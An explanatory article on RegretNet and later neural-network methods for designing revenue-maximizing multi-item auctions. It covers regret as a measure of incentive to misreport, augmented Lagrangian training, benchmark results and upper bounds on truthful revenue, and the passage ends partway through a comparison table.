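# RegretNet and Differentiable Economics: Designing Auctions with Neural Networks

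## Why selling several items at once is hard

Economists have known since 1981 how to sell one item for the most money, but they still have no general answer for two. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2019) describes RegretNet, a neural network that takes the bids in an auction and computes who gets which items and what each bidder pays, and reports its first results. Its developers train it to raise as much revenue as possible while leaving bidders almost nothing to gain by lying about what the items are worth to them.

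### The seller's problem

Each bidder knows what the items are worth to her, but the seller has only a probability distribution for each bidder's values, perhaps from past sales. A seller who knew the values could charge each bidder slightly less than the most she would pay. The seller has to ask instead, and a bidder who expects her answer to set her price has good reason to understate her values.

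An auction is one kind of mechanism, which is to say a rule that turns reports into an outcome and, where there is money, payments. It has two parts. The allocation rule $g$ fixes who gets each item for every possible set of bids, possibly with a probability (an allocation of 0.5 is a coin toss for the item). The payment rule $p$ fixes what each bidder pays. A bidder's utility is the value of what she receives minus her payment. If bidder $i$ has true values $v_i$ and the bids are $b$, that is

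$$u_i(v_i; b) = v_i(g_i(b)) - p_i(b).$$

An additive bidder values a set of items at the sum of the items' individual values. A unit-demand bidder, such as a traveller looking for a room tonight, has use for only one item, so a set is worth only the value of the item they value most. The examples below all have additive bidders.

Economists want an auction to be truthful and individually rational. An auction is truthful, or dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC), if no bidder can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. It is individually rational if a truthful bidder never ends up worse off than by staying away.

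Requiring an auction to make honest bidding worthwhile reduces a seller's revenue less than it might seem to. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (2002) explains the standard argument, the revelation principle, in terms of an interface. If bidders in an auction have a best way of distorting their bids, an interface can take each bidder's true values and do the distorting for her. She then has no reason to lie to the interface, and the outcome is the same as before.

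### One item

When a seller offers one item to a single buyer, a posted price of $p$ earns $p(1-F(p))$ on average, where $F(p)$ is the chance that the buyer's value lies below $p$. The seller picks the price that maximizes this amount. If the value is uniform on [0,1], the best price is 0.5 and the average revenue is 0.25. Roger Myerson proved in 1981 that no other way of selling the item earns more, including haggling or a menu that sells a half chance of the item for less. Hart and Nisan (2012) point out in *Approximate Revenue Maximization with Multiple Items* that when several buyers compete, the same price becomes the reserve in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the runner-up's bid or the reserve, whichever is larger.

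*Optimal Auctions Through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2021), an overview for a general computing audience, gives an example with two bidders whose values are uniform on [0,1]. A plain second-price auction earns 1/3 on average. A reserve price of 1/2 raises that to 5/12, even though it leaves the item unsold one time in four.

Myerson's general rule also covers bidders whose values are drawn from different distributions. It converts each bid into a "virtual value" by subtracting an amount that depends on the bidder's distribution. The bidder with the highest virtual value wins the item, provided that value is not negative. If a bidder's value is uniform on [0,1], a bid of $v$ becomes $2v-1$, which is zero at $v = 0.5$, so the reserve price is 0.5.

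Selling a single item is tractable because a bidder's private information is one number, so she can lie only by overstating or understating it. An allocation rule can be part of a truthful auction exactly when a higher bid never lowers the bidder's chance of winning. The allocation rule then almost completely determines the payments.

### Two items

When a seller offers two items to one additive buyer, selling each at its own best price can fail to maximize revenue, even if the buyer's values for the items are independent. Hart and Nisan show this with very small examples. Suppose each value is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The seller can earn at most 1 per item on average, so selling separately brings in 2. But the pair is worth at least 3 to the buyer with probability 3/4, so a bundle priced at 3 earns 2.25 on average. If the possible values are 0 and 1 instead, selling separately is better,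 earning 1 compared with 0.75 for the bundle.

Bundling helps because a high value for one item tends to offset a low value for the other. The sum of two independent values varies less, relative to its size, than either value alone, so the seller can price the bundle with more confidence. Bundling hurts when the buyer often wants only one of the items.

In the standard test case, the buyer's values for the two items are both uniform on [0,1]. Selling the items separately at 0.5 each gives an expected revenue of 0.25 per item. A bundle at price $s$ (up to 1) goes unsold if the two values sum to less than $s$. This happens with probability $s^2/2$, so the bundle's expected revenue is $s(1-s^2/2)$, which is largest at $s=\sqrt{2/3}$, about 0.816. The optimal mechanism earns more than either by offering a menu, a list of allocations with prices, and giving the buyer the option that is best for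 her. It charges $2/3$ for either item alone and $(4-\sqrt{2})/3$ for both, a solution that Giannakopoulos (2014) credits to Alejandro Manelli and Daniel Vincent in *A Note on Selling Optimally Two Uniformly Distributed Goods*.

| Offer | Price | Buyer leaves empty-handed | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each item separately | 0.5 each | 1/4 | 0.500 |
| Bundle only | about 0.816 | 1/3 | about 0.544 |
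| Optimal menu | 2/3 for one, about 0.862 for both | 1/3 | about 0.549 |

The optimal menu earns extra revenue from buyers such as one with values 0.75 and 0.05, who turns down a bundle at 0.816 but pays 0.667 for the first item alone. It loses the sale to a buyer with values 0.42 and 0.42, who would have bought the bundle at 0.816 but finds the optimal menu's bundle too expensive. Overall, the optimal menu earns nearly ten per cent more than separate sale but under one per cent more than the bundle alone. That small gain is useful context for later comparisons between auctions that differ in the third decimal.

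With two items, the prices interact because the buyer compares every option with every other. If the seller raises the price of one item, some of its buyers switch to the bundle and others leave. The buyer can also misreport both values at once, in any combination. *Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Two Items to a Single Buyer* (Thirumulanathan, Sundaresan and Narahari, 2016) builds on the exact condition for truthfulness, which goes back to Jean-Charles Rochet. A mechanism for one buyer is truthful if and only if her utility, as a function of her values, is continuous and convex and has slopes equal to the allocation probabilities. The seller therefore has to search over convex functions of two variables, and no shortcut like Myerson's is available.

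Small changes in the distribution also change the form of the optimal menu. Giannakopoulos, following Gregory Pavlov, reports that if both value ranges move from [0,1] to $[c, c+1]$, the best menu contains lotteries when $c$ is between 0 and about 0.077, and the seller should offer only the bundle once $c$ reaches that threshold. Thirumulanathan and colleagues solved the uniform case for arbitrary rectangles of values and needed eight different menu structures to cover it. *A Tale of Two Monopolies* (2025) reports that the optimal menu for other simple distributions may need infinitely many bundles.

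The seller's revenue can also fall when a buyer values the items more. If a menu offers item A for 1, item B for 2 and the pair for 4, a buyer who values A at 1 and B at 2.3 does best to buy B and pays 2. A buyer who values them at 2 and 2.7 does best to buy A and pays 1. *Monotonic Mechanisms for Selling Multiple Goods* (2022) starts from a similar result by Sergiu Hart and Philip Reny, that even the highest revenue a seller can obtain may fall when the buyer's values rise.

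Giannakopoulos and Hahn (2026), in *On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions*, still describe the maximum revenue from several items as "generally elusive" even with a single bidder. Guaranteeing a share of that maximum is easier. They prove that, for one additive buyer with independent values, the better of selling the items separately and selling them all as one bundle always earns at least 40% of the maximum. When such a buyer's values for two items have the same distribution, selling the items separately always earns at least 78%.

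Much less is known about auctions with more than one bidder. In *Automated Design of Revenue-Maximizing Combinatorial Auctions*, Sandholm and Likhodedov (2015) called the problem unsolved even for two bidders and two items. In *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*, Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026) know of no closed-form solution for the optimal truthful auction beyond very restricted cases, notably one where each value can take only two levels. Because they lack a formula, they compute certified upper bounds on revenue.

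### Putting a number on the gain from lying

Truthfulness as defined above is all or nothing. RegretNet needs a quantity that can shrink during training, and its developers use regret: the most a bidder could have gained by misreporting, with the other bids held fixed. Write $v_{-i}$ for the other bidders' values and $v_i'$ for a misreport. Then

$$\text{rgt}_i(v) = \max_{v_i'} \; u_i(v_i; (v_i', v_{-i})) - u_i(v_i; (v_i, v_{-i})).$$

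If a bidder values a single item at 0.8 and her rival bids 0.5, her regret depends on the auction's payment rule. In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid. If she bids honestly, she wins but pays 0.8, which leaves her with a utility of zero. She could have won with a bid just above 0.5, and her utility approaches 0.3 as that bid approaches 0.5, so her regret is 0.3. In a second-price auction, an honest bid wins the item at a price of 0.5 and gives her a utility of 0.3. No other bid would give her more, so her regret is zero.

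Researchers usually report regret as an average over valuation profiles, which list every bidder's true values. For two honest bidders with values uniform on [0,1], the first-price auction has an average regret of 1/6 per bidder. Regret cannot be negative, because a bidder can always report the truth. If the average is exactly zero, the auction is therefore truthful, except perhaps on a set of profiles with total probability zero.

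Revenue figures mean little without this second number. With honest bids, the first-price auction would earn 2/3, twice what the second-price auction earns. But real bidders would bid less than their values. In the standard equilibrium each bids half her value, so the seller earns 1/3, the same as in the second-price auction.

### Auction design as a linear program

In 2002, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm, then at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed automated mechanism design, which uses computation to find a mechanism for a given setting. This is a more modest goal than proving a theorem for every distribution. Their paper deals with decisions without payments, such as votes. The mechanism can choose outcomes by lottery, and the unknowns are the probabilities of each outcome for each combination of reports. A participant's expected utility is a weighted sum of these probabilities,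 so the requirement that honesty be at least as good as a particular lie is a linear inequality. The designer's objective is also linear, so the result is a linear program, a type of problem for which good solvers have existed for decades. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that without lotteries the problem is NP-complete even with two participants, so no efficient method for it is known.

They went on to designers with interests of their own, such as a seller, in *Self-interested Automated Mechanism Design and Implications for Optimal Combinatorial Auctions*. For a revenue-maximizing auction, Jiang and colleagues write the program out as follows. Cut every bidder's value for every item down to a grid of $k$ levels. For each valuation profile $v$ on the grid, which occurs with probability $f(v)$, let $x_{ij}(v)$ be the chance that bidder $i$ gets item $j$, and $p_i(v)$ her payment. Then

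$$\text{maximize } \sum_v f(v) \sum_i p_i(v)$$

subject to

$$\sum_j x_{ij}(v)\,v_{ij} - p_i(v) \;\ge\; \sum_j x_{ij}(v_i', v_{-i})\,v_{ij} - p_i(v_i', v_{-i})$$

for every bidder, profile and misreport, and $\sum_i x_{ij}(v) \le 1$ so that no item goes out twice. Individual rationality comes in through one extra report, "stay away", which wins nothing and costs nothing.

This works well on small problems. *Applications of Automated Mechanism Design* describes the first implementation, which produced Myerson's auction from scratch. But with $n$ bidders, $m$ items and $k$ levels per value, there are $k^{nm}$ profiles, and the program needs variables and constraints for each one. Two bidders, three items and five levels per value already make $5^6 = 15{,}625$ profiles. Each profile has six allocation probabilities and two payments, for a total of 125,000 variables. Each bidder also has 124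 alternatives to the truth in every profile, which makes about 3.9 million constraints. Dütting and colleagues ran a program of this size as a comparison for RegretNet. With three bidders and ten items, the same coarse grid has $5^{30}$ profiles, or roughly $9\times10^{20}$, which is more than any computer can store.

Coarse grids have another drawback, described in the 2025 survey *Automated Mechanism Design* by Curry, Fan and colleagues. Real bids fall between the grid points. Rounding them to the nearest point extends the mechanism to all bids but makes some lies profitable again.

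One approach is to search only within a family of mechanisms described by a few parameters. Guo and Conitzer (2010) took this approach in *Computationally Feasible Automated Mechanism Design*, as did Sandholm and Likhodedov, who tuned bidder weights and allocation bonuses within a family of truthful auctions. However, the best auction may lie outside the family. RegretNet instead includes auctions that are not truthful in its search and pushes regret towards zero during training.

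### From preprint to journal

The RegretNet paper first went online on 12 June 2017. The conference version appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in June 2019, with public code. Its five authors were Paul Dütting, then at the London School of Economics, and Zhe Feng, Harikrishna Narasimhan, David Parkes and Sai Srivatsa Ravindranath, all then at Harvard. The same five published a shorter overview in *Communications of the ACM* in August 2021. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2024), the 53-page journal version, appeared in the *Journal of the ACM* with the added subtitle *Advances in Differentiable Economics*.

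## How RegretNet represents and trains an auction

RegretNet consists of two neural networks with the same input, a list of every bidder's bid for every item. The allocation network computes who gets what, and the payment network computes what each bidder pays. Both are ordinary feed-forward networks, in which each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a smooth S-shaped function. Training changes only the weights, written $w$ for both networks together. Each choice of weights defines an auction. A small change in the weights changes the auction only slightly, so a computer can improve the auction step by step by following a gradient.

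### One set of bids, from start to finish

For each item $j$, the allocation network computes a score $s_{ij}$ for every bidder $i$ and one more for a dummy bidder, who stands for leaving the item unsold. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n+1} e^{s_{kj}}}$$

The probabilities for an item, including the dummy's, always add up to 1, so the network cannot give the same item away twice. Here is an example with two bidders, two items and invented scores:

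| | Bids (item 1, item 2) | Scores | Chance of item 1 | Chance of item 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 0.8, 0.3 | 2, 0 | 0.665 | 0.090 |
| Bidder 2 | 0.5, 0.6 | 1, 2 | 0.245 | 0.665 |
| Dummy | none | 0, 1 | 0.090 | 0.245 |

According to her own bids, bidder 1 receives an expected value of 0.665 × 0.8 + 0.090 × 0.3 = 0.559. The payment network computes a fraction $\tilde p_i$ between 0 and 1 for each bidder and charges her that share of her reported value:

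$$p_i = \tilde p_i \sum_j z_{ij}\, b_{ij}$$

If the fractions are 0.6 and 0.7, bidder 1 pays 0.335, bidder 2 pays 0.365, and the seller earns 0.700.

Since the fraction cannot exceed 1, an honest bidder never pays more than the expected value of what she receives. Every auction the network can represent is therefore individually rational, even before training. The payment is an average over the lottery's outcomes, so a bidder may be charged even if she wins nothing. To avoid this, the seller can draw the lottery first and then charge the same fraction of the reported value of the items she wins.

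Each item has its own softmax, but the items share the network's inner layers. As Dütting and colleagues point out, a bidder's chances of getting different items can therefore move together, so the network can still learn to bundle items.

This structure does not by itself make the auction truthful. Suppose bidder 1 lowers her bid for item 1 from 0.8 to 0.6, her chance of getting it falls to 0.60, and everything else stays the same. She now pays 0.232 for a lottery worth 0.507 to her at her true values. Her utility rises from 0.224 to 0.275, so her regret in the original auction is at least 0.051. Training has to find weights that remove such opportunities to gain by misreporting.

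### Bidders who want only one item

If a truthful auction gives a unit-demand bidder several items, the seller can instead give the bidder only their favorite of those items and earn the same revenue. The allocation network therefore has to assign each item to at most one bidder and give each bidder at most one item.

A softmax per item ensures only that each item is allocated at most once. It might still give bidder 1 a 0.7 chance of item 1 and a 0.6 chance of item 2, which add up to 1.3 when she may receive at most one item. The network therefore computes a second set of scores and applies a softmax to each bidder's row, with a dummy item for "nothing". Suppose this gives her 0.55 and 0.35, with 0.10 for nothing. For each item, the network uses the smaller of its two probabilities, here 0.55 and 0.35. The results are never larger than the probabilities from either softmax, so both limits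 hold. Dütting and colleagues prove that this construction excludes no feasible allocation. By a theorem of Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann, the seller can carry out any such table of probabilities as a lottery over assignments of whole items.

The same method works when a bidder can assign any value to any bundle of items. The network has one output for each pair of bidder and bundle, which is the minimum of a softmax over the bidder's bundles and one softmax for each item in the bundle. With ten items, each bidder would have to submit 1,023 bids, so Dütting and colleagues use this version only for a few items.

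The minimum enforces only upper limits, so it cannot guarantee, for example, that a bidder receives exactly two items. *Learning Revenue-Maximizing Auctions With Differentiable Matching* (Curry, Lyi and colleagues, 2022) replaces the minimum with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of a table until they have the required totals.

### The training problem

Most neural networks learn from examples with correct answers attached. Nobody knows the optimal auction here, so there are no answers to copy. The training data are valuation profiles drawn from the bidders' distributions, and the measure of success is the revenue from honest bids:

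$$\max_w \; \mathbb{E}_v\Big[\sum_i p_i^w(v)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_v\big[\text{rgt}_i^w(v)\big] = 0 \text{ for every bidder } i$$

The superscript $w$ marks quantities that depend on the weights. Without the constraint, the network would charge each bidder her full reported value. In practice, averages over a sample of $L$ profiles replace both expectations, and $\widehat{\text{rgt}}_i(w)$ denotes bidder $i$'s average regret in the sample.

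Gradient methods work best without hard constraints, so Dütting and colleagues move the constraint into the objective with a standard technique, the augmented Lagrangian. The computer minimizes

$$C_\rho(w;\lambda) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_i p_i^w(v^{(\ell)}) \;+\; \sum_i \lambda_i\, \widehat{\text{rgt}}_i(w) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2}\Big(\sum_i \widehat{\text{rgt}}_i(w)\Big)^2$$

The leading term is average revenue with a minus sign. The middle term charges a price $\lambda_i$, called a multiplier, for each unit of bidder $i$'s regret. The last term penalizes the square of total regret, with a strength set by $\rho$. From time to time the computer raises each multiplier according to the regret that remains:

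$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \lambda_i + \rho\, \widehat{\text{rgt}}_i(w)$$

The squared penalty alone does not eliminate regret because it is very weak when regret is near zero. Suppose there is one bidder, each unit of regret $r$ adds 5 units of revenue, and $\rho = 100$. With the multiplier at zero, training maximizes $5r - 50r^2$ and settles at $r = 0.05$. The update then raises the multiplier by 100 × 0.05 = 5, which cancels the gain from regret and moves the optimum to $r = 0$. In a real auction, revenue does not rise linearly with regret, so this takes many updates.

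Regret is never negative, so the multipliers never decrease. In Dütting and colleagues' training curves, training prioritizes revenue at the start and lower regret later.

### Two nested loops

To compute regret, the computer needs each bidder's best misreport, and that changes whenever the weights change. Training therefore runs one optimization inside another:

1. Take a batch of 128 valuation profiles.
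2. For each bidder in each profile, start from some misreport $v_i'$ and improve it with 25 steps of gradient ascent on her own utility, holding the other bids and the weights fixed: $v_i' \leftarrow v_i' + \gamma\, \nabla_{v_i'} u_i^w(v_i; (v_i', v_{-i}))$, with $\gamma = 0.1$.
3. Hold these misreports fixed and change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers $C_\rho$.
4. After every 100 batches, raise the multipliers.

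The inner loop searches for profitable lies, and the outer loop changes the auction to make those lies less profitable. Dütting and colleagues liken this to adversarial learning, in which one optimizer searches for weaknesses in what another produces.

Training makes up to 80 passes through 640,000 profiles, updating the weights up to 400,000 times and the multipliers up to 4,000 times. To avoid repeating work, the program stores the misreports it finds and resumes the search from them when the same batch comes up again, so the search for one profile can total 2,000 steps. The penalty strength $\rho$ starts at 1 and increases every two passes.

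Neither loop is certain to find the best answer. The outer problem is not convex, so training may settle on an auction that is only locally optimal. Gradient ascent in the inner loop can likewise stop at a misreport that is only better than similar ones. Any gain it finds is real, but a larger one may exist, so the computed figure is a lower bound on regret.

### What the generalization bound guarantees

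A network trained on a finite sample might do well on those profiles and badly on new ones. Dütting and colleagues prove a bound on this gap. They scale all values to at most 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, every auction the network can represent then satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \text{rgt}_i(w) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \widehat{\text{rgt}}_i(w) + 2\Delta_L + C'\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{L}}$$

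Here $\text{rgt}_i(w)$ is bidder $i$'s expected regret on new profiles and $C'$ is a constant. A similar inequality holds for revenue. The term $\Delta_L$ grows with the size of the network and shrinks with the sample, roughly as

$$\sqrt{\frac{R\,d\,\log(L\,W\max\{K, mn\})}{L}}$$

for $R$ hidden layers of $K$ units, $d$ weights in total and a limit $W$ on the sum of their absolute sizes.

The bound implies that low regret on a large enough sample carries over to new profiles from the same distribution, but it does not guarantee that training will reach low regret or high revenue. Because the bound concerns average regret, bidders may still gain a lot by lying in a few profiles. It also assumes the exact regret on the sample, while gradient ascent gives only a lower bound on that regret.

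The bound is too loose to be informative at the sample size used in the experiments. A network for two bidders and two items, with two hidden layers of 100 units, has about 22,000 weights. With $L = 640{,}000$, the formula gives a $\Delta_L$ of about 1.1, even before accounting for the size of the weights and the constant in front. Regret on this scale cannot exceed 1. The evidence that the learned auctions carry over to new bidders is therefore their performance on fresh profiles.

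### One buyer: checking against known answers

Dütting and colleagues tested each learned auction on 10,000 new valuation profiles, searching more thoroughly for profitable misreports than they had during training. For each bidder and profile, they tried 1,000 random starting misreports, ran 2,000 steps of gradient ascent, and kept the largest gain in utility.

The researchers first tested RegretNet on five cases with one buyer and two items, for which economists had already worked out the optimal auction. The average regret was below 0.001 in all five.

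| Buyer's values for the two items | Best truthful revenue | RegretNet's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, both uniform on [0,1] | 0.550 | 0.554 |
| Additive, uniform on [4,16] and [4,7] | 9.781 | 9.734 |
| Additive, uniform on the triangle (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) | 0.388 | 0.392 |
| Unit-demand, both uniform on [0,1] | 0.384 | 0.384 |
| Unit-demand, both uniform on [2,3] | 2.137 | 2.137 |

Dütting and colleagues plotted the learned allocation rules, showing how the chance of receiving each item varied with the buyer's two values. The regions in the plots closely followed the boundaries of the theoretical optimum, although training used no information about those boundaries. This match is stronger evidence than the revenue figures alone, because quite different menus can earn nearly the same revenue, as the bundle and the optimal menu do in the top row.

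### How revenue can exceed the optimum

In two rows of the table, RegretNet earns more than the "best" revenue, which is the maximum for truthful auctions only. An auction with a little regret can exceed it. RegretNet's revenue is also calculated assuming honest bids, as in the first-price example. Chance may contribute too, because with 10,000 test profiles the average revenue in the top row has a standard error of about 0.004, which is as large as the gap.

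Allowing a very small average regret can raise revenue by a surprisingly large amount. Take one item and one buyer with a value uniform on [0,1], where no truthful auction earns more than 0.25. Suppose the seller charges 0.53 to buyers who report more than 0.53. She sells buyers who report between 0.47 and 0.53 a lottery ticket whose chance of winning rises linearly from 0 to 1 across that range, priced at the chance of winning times the reported value. With honest bids this earns about 0.264, nearly 6% more than the best truthful auction. Only buyers with values between 0.47 and 0.59 can gain by lying, and none of them gains more than 0.015. The average regret over all buyers is 0.0006, which would appear in the table as "below 0.001".

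RegretNet's outputs vary continuously with the bids, but in the optimal auction a bidder's chance of winning often jumps from 0 to 1. Every auction it learns must therefore replace the jump with a slope, however steep, and bids on that slope win with a probability between 0 and 1.

### Several bidders

No optimal auction was known for settings with more than one bidder. For two bidders and two items, Dütting and colleagues compared RegretNet with the best results of Sandholm and Likhodedov, who had searched two families of affine maximizer auctions. These are truthful auctions that pick the outcome with the highest weighted and adjusted total value. For ten items, the benchmark was either a separate Myerson auction for each item or one Myerson auction for the whole bundle, whichever earned more revenue. Separate auctions earned more than the bundle in both ten-item settings.

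| Setting | RegretNet's revenue | Average regret | Best benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders, 2 items, additive, values on [0,1] | 0.878 | < 0.001 | 0.862 | 1.9% |
| 2 bidders, 2 items, values on [1,2], pair worth up to 1 more or less than the sum | 2.871 | < 0.001 | 2.765 | 3.8% |
| The same, but one bidder's values on [1,5] | 4.270 | < 0.001 | 4.209 | 1.4% |
| 3 bidders, 10 items, additive, values on [0,1] | 5.541 | < 0.002 | 5.310 | 4.4% |
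| 5 bidders, 10 items, additive, values on [0,1] | 6.778 | < 0.005 | 6.716 | 0.9% |

Dütting and colleagues considered it "highly unlikely" that the remaining regret explained the gains with two bidders, because similar regret had added only about 0.7% to revenue in the one-buyer case with a known optimum. This is reasonable evidence about how the training procedure tends to behave, but it is an argument by analogy. As the lottery example shows, an average regret below 0.001 does not in itself rule out a gain of several per cent. Only a proved upper bound on truthful revenue, of the kind Jiang and colleagues compute, could settle the question.

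The result for five bidders is the weakest, with the smallest gain and the largest regret. In theory, though, the gain should be small, because separate Myerson auctions become optimal as the number of bidders grows.

### Nine hours against 69

Dütting and colleagues also compared RegretNet with the five-level linear program for two bidders and three items, with values uniform on [0,1]. They rounded the test bids to the nearest level.

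| Method | Revenue | Average regret | Average loss to honest bidders | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 1.291 | < 0.001 | 0 | about 9 hours |
| Linear program | 1.53 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 69 hours |

The linear program's higher revenue is an artefact of rounding. A bidder whose value is rounded up may have to pay more than the items are worth to her, so the auction is no longer individually rational. A finer grid would reduce this problem, but the linear programs for finer grids did not finish within a week. For comparison, separate Myerson auctions would earn 1.25.

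RegretNet's advantage over the linear program grows with the size of the problem. With five bidders and ten items, RegretNet trained in under 13 hours, while solving the linear program is infeasible. On very small problems with only a few possible values, the linear program is better because it finds the exact optimum, which RegretNet does not.

### Later networks of the same kind

Several later networks keep the penalty on regret and change other parts of the design. *Auction Learning as a Two-Player Game* (Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg, 2021) trains another network to produce the misreports, which replaces the separate gradient search for every profile. Its loss function also omits the multipliers and penalty schedule that make RegretNet laborious to tune. RegretFormer, the network in *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022), uses attention layers, which let one network handle varying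 numbers of bidders and items, whereas RegretNet needs a new network for each size. Its loss function uses a regret budget, an acceptable level of regret that the designer sets in advance. CITransNet, from *A Context-Integrated Transformer-Based Neural Network for Auction Design* (Duan, Tang and colleagues, 2022), also uses attention and takes public information about the bidders and items as input along with the bids.

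## Whether bidders can still gain by lying

RegretNet and its successors reduce regret but do not eliminate it, so a bidder who studies the auction may still find a profitable lie. The published figures do not show how much she could gain, because they are averages and depend on a search that can miss the most profitable misreport.

### What a small regret figure leaves open

An average regret of 0.001 can describe very different auctions. Every bidder might be able to gain 0.001 by lying, which is hardly worth the effort of working out how. Or one bidder in a hundred might be able to gain 0.1 and the rest nothing, so those few would have good reason to lie. Dütting and colleagues average regret over bidders as well as valuation profiles. In their largest test, with five bidders, an average of 0.005 would mean the bidders' regrets total 0.025.

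The search for profitable lies adds a second uncertainty. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* used 50 gradient steps for this search during training and 1,000 afterwards. The longer search gave a higher estimate of the gain from lying, relative to revenue, in 26 of 30 comparisons. The largest increase was for RegretNet with three bidders and ten items, where the estimate roughly quadrupled.

The same experiments also tested networks with lies found against other networks. With one buyer and two items, EquivariantNet had a regret of 0.00071 under lies found against it, but 0.00129 under lies found against RegretFormer. Two networks with the same reported regret may therefore differ in how much bidders can gain by lying.

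### What it would cost to remove the regret

With a single additive buyer, a seller can always convert a slightly untruthful auction into a truthful one. Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg (2020), in *Auction learning as a two-player game*, give the price of doing so, in a result they credit to Noam Nisan. From an auction with average revenue $P$ and average regret $R$, the seller can obtain a truthful auction with revenue

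$$P^* = \left(\sqrt{P} - \sqrt{R}\right)^2.$$

To derive the formula, suppose the seller puts every outcome of the original auction on a menu, cuts all the prices by a fraction $\varepsilon$, and lets the buyer choose. The buyer cannot gain by lying, because the menu does not depend on her report. Suppose that in the original auction she paid $p$ when honest and had regret $r$, and that she now picks an option whose old price was $p'$. At the old prices, that option was at most $r$ better for her than honesty. The discount saves her $\varepsilon p'$ on it and would have saved her $\varepsilon p$ on the honest outcome, so she picks it only if $\varepsilon p' \ge \varepsilon p - r$. The old price of her choice is therefore at least $p - r/\varepsilon$, and the seller's average revenue is at least $(1-\varepsilon)(P - R/\varepsilon)$. The best discount is $\varepsilon = \sqrt{R/P}$, which gives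 the formula.

In RegretNet's first test case, one buyer with two uniform values, revenue was 0.554 and regret was below 0.001. Taking the regret as exactly 0.001, the discount is about 4.2% and the guaranteed revenue is $(0.7443 - 0.0316)^2$, or about 0.508. Selling the bundle at a fixed price earns 0.544 and gives the buyer no reason to lie. The converted auction may well earn more than 0.508, but a regret of 0.001 doesn't guarantee it. The loss depends on the square root of the regret, so cutting regret to a tenth removes only about two thirds of the loss. At a regret of 0.0001, the guarantee is 0.539.

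Rahme and colleagues also use the formula to rank auctions. An auction with revenue of 1.00 and regret of 0.01 ranks above one with revenue of 1.01 and regret of 0.02, because the first has a guarantee of 0.81 and the second about 0.75.

Whether the formula holds for several bidders is a major open problem. If the seller discounts each bidder's menu separately, two bidders may pick the same item. The known conversions for several bidders reach only a weaker kind of truthfulness, in which honesty is a bidder's best choice on average as long as the other bidders are honest too. Wang, Jiang and Parkes (2024) wrote in *GemNet* that they knew of no way to turn an auction with RegretNet's kind of regret into a fully truthful one.

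### A ceiling on truthful revenue

Jiang and colleagues compute an upper bound on the revenue of any truthful auction. If an auction earns more than this bound, some of its revenue must come from regret.

The argument starts from the linear program for auction design, which has one constraint for every possible lie. Each constraint has a multiplier $\lambda_i(v_i, v_i')$, a non-negative weight on the requirement that a bidder with values $v_i$ should not prefer to report $v_i'$. In a truthful auction, a bidder earns at least as much by being honest as by lying, so adding the weighted differences to the revenue cannot lower it. With the right weights, all the payments cancel, and the remaining sum depends only on who gets which item.

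The payments cancel exactly when the multipliers form a balanced flow. Picture each possible $v_i$ as a node. It receives the probability $f(v)$ of the profile, plus whatever flows in from other nodes, and it must pass all of this on, either to other nodes or to a drain that stands for staying away. Any balanced flow then defines virtual values, much like Myerson's:

$$\Phi_{ij}(v) = v_{ij} - \frac{1}{f(v)} \sum_{v_i'} \lambda_i(v_i', v_i)\,(v_{ij}' - v_{ij})$$

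The ceiling on revenue is the average, over valuation profiles, of the highest virtual value for each item, counting negative ones as zero.

In a simple example, there is one item and one buyer, whose value is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The half unit of probability at 2 flows to 1, and the full unit now at 1 flows to the drain. The virtual value at 2 is 2, and at 1 it is $1 - \frac{1}{0.5}\times 0.5 \times (2-1) = 0$. The ceiling is therefore $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 0 = 1$, which equals what the best auction earns. If both nodes drained directly, the ceiling would be 1.5, which is correct but of little use.

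The number of multipliers grows very quickly, so Jiang and colleagues use a neural network to generate them. The ceiling is valid only if the flow balances, and a network that produced the multipliers directly would almost never balance them. Their network instead takes the other bidders' values and produces routing probabilities, which are the shares of each node's flow that go to every other node and to the drain. Solving a system of linear equations then gives the one flow that fits those shares, and this flow balances whatever the network's weights are. Training lowers the ceiling by gradient descent. If the network is badly trained, the ceiling is higher than necessary but still valid.

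The calculation so far uses a grid, but real values are continuous. For uniform distributions, Jiang and colleagues copy the flow from each grid point to all the values that round up to it. The virtual value of a continuous value is then its grid point's virtual value minus the rounding distance. If 0.49 rounds up to 0.50, for example, its virtual value is 0.01 less than that of 0.50. Averaging over these distances also lowers the ceiling. With two bidders, two items and ten levels per value, the ceiling falls from 1.023 to 0.944, and a grid of 50 levels lowers it to 0.892. For one buyer and two items, where the optimum is 0.549, a grid of 200 levels gives a ceiling of 0.552.

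For other distributions, the proof needs a correction term that shrinks as the grid gets finer but is large on coarse grids. Jiang and colleagues leave this term out of their figures for non-uniform values, so those figures are upper bounds only for the grid version of the problem.

### Did RegretNet exceed the ceiling?

Jiang and colleagues compare their ceilings with GemNet, an exactly truthful design described below, and with figures they label RegretNet.

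| Additive bidders, values uniform on [0,1] | GemNet | Ceiling | Labelled "RegretNet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders, 2 items | 0.876 | 0.892 | 0.908 |
| 3 bidders, 2 items | 1.079 | 1.120 | 1.111 |

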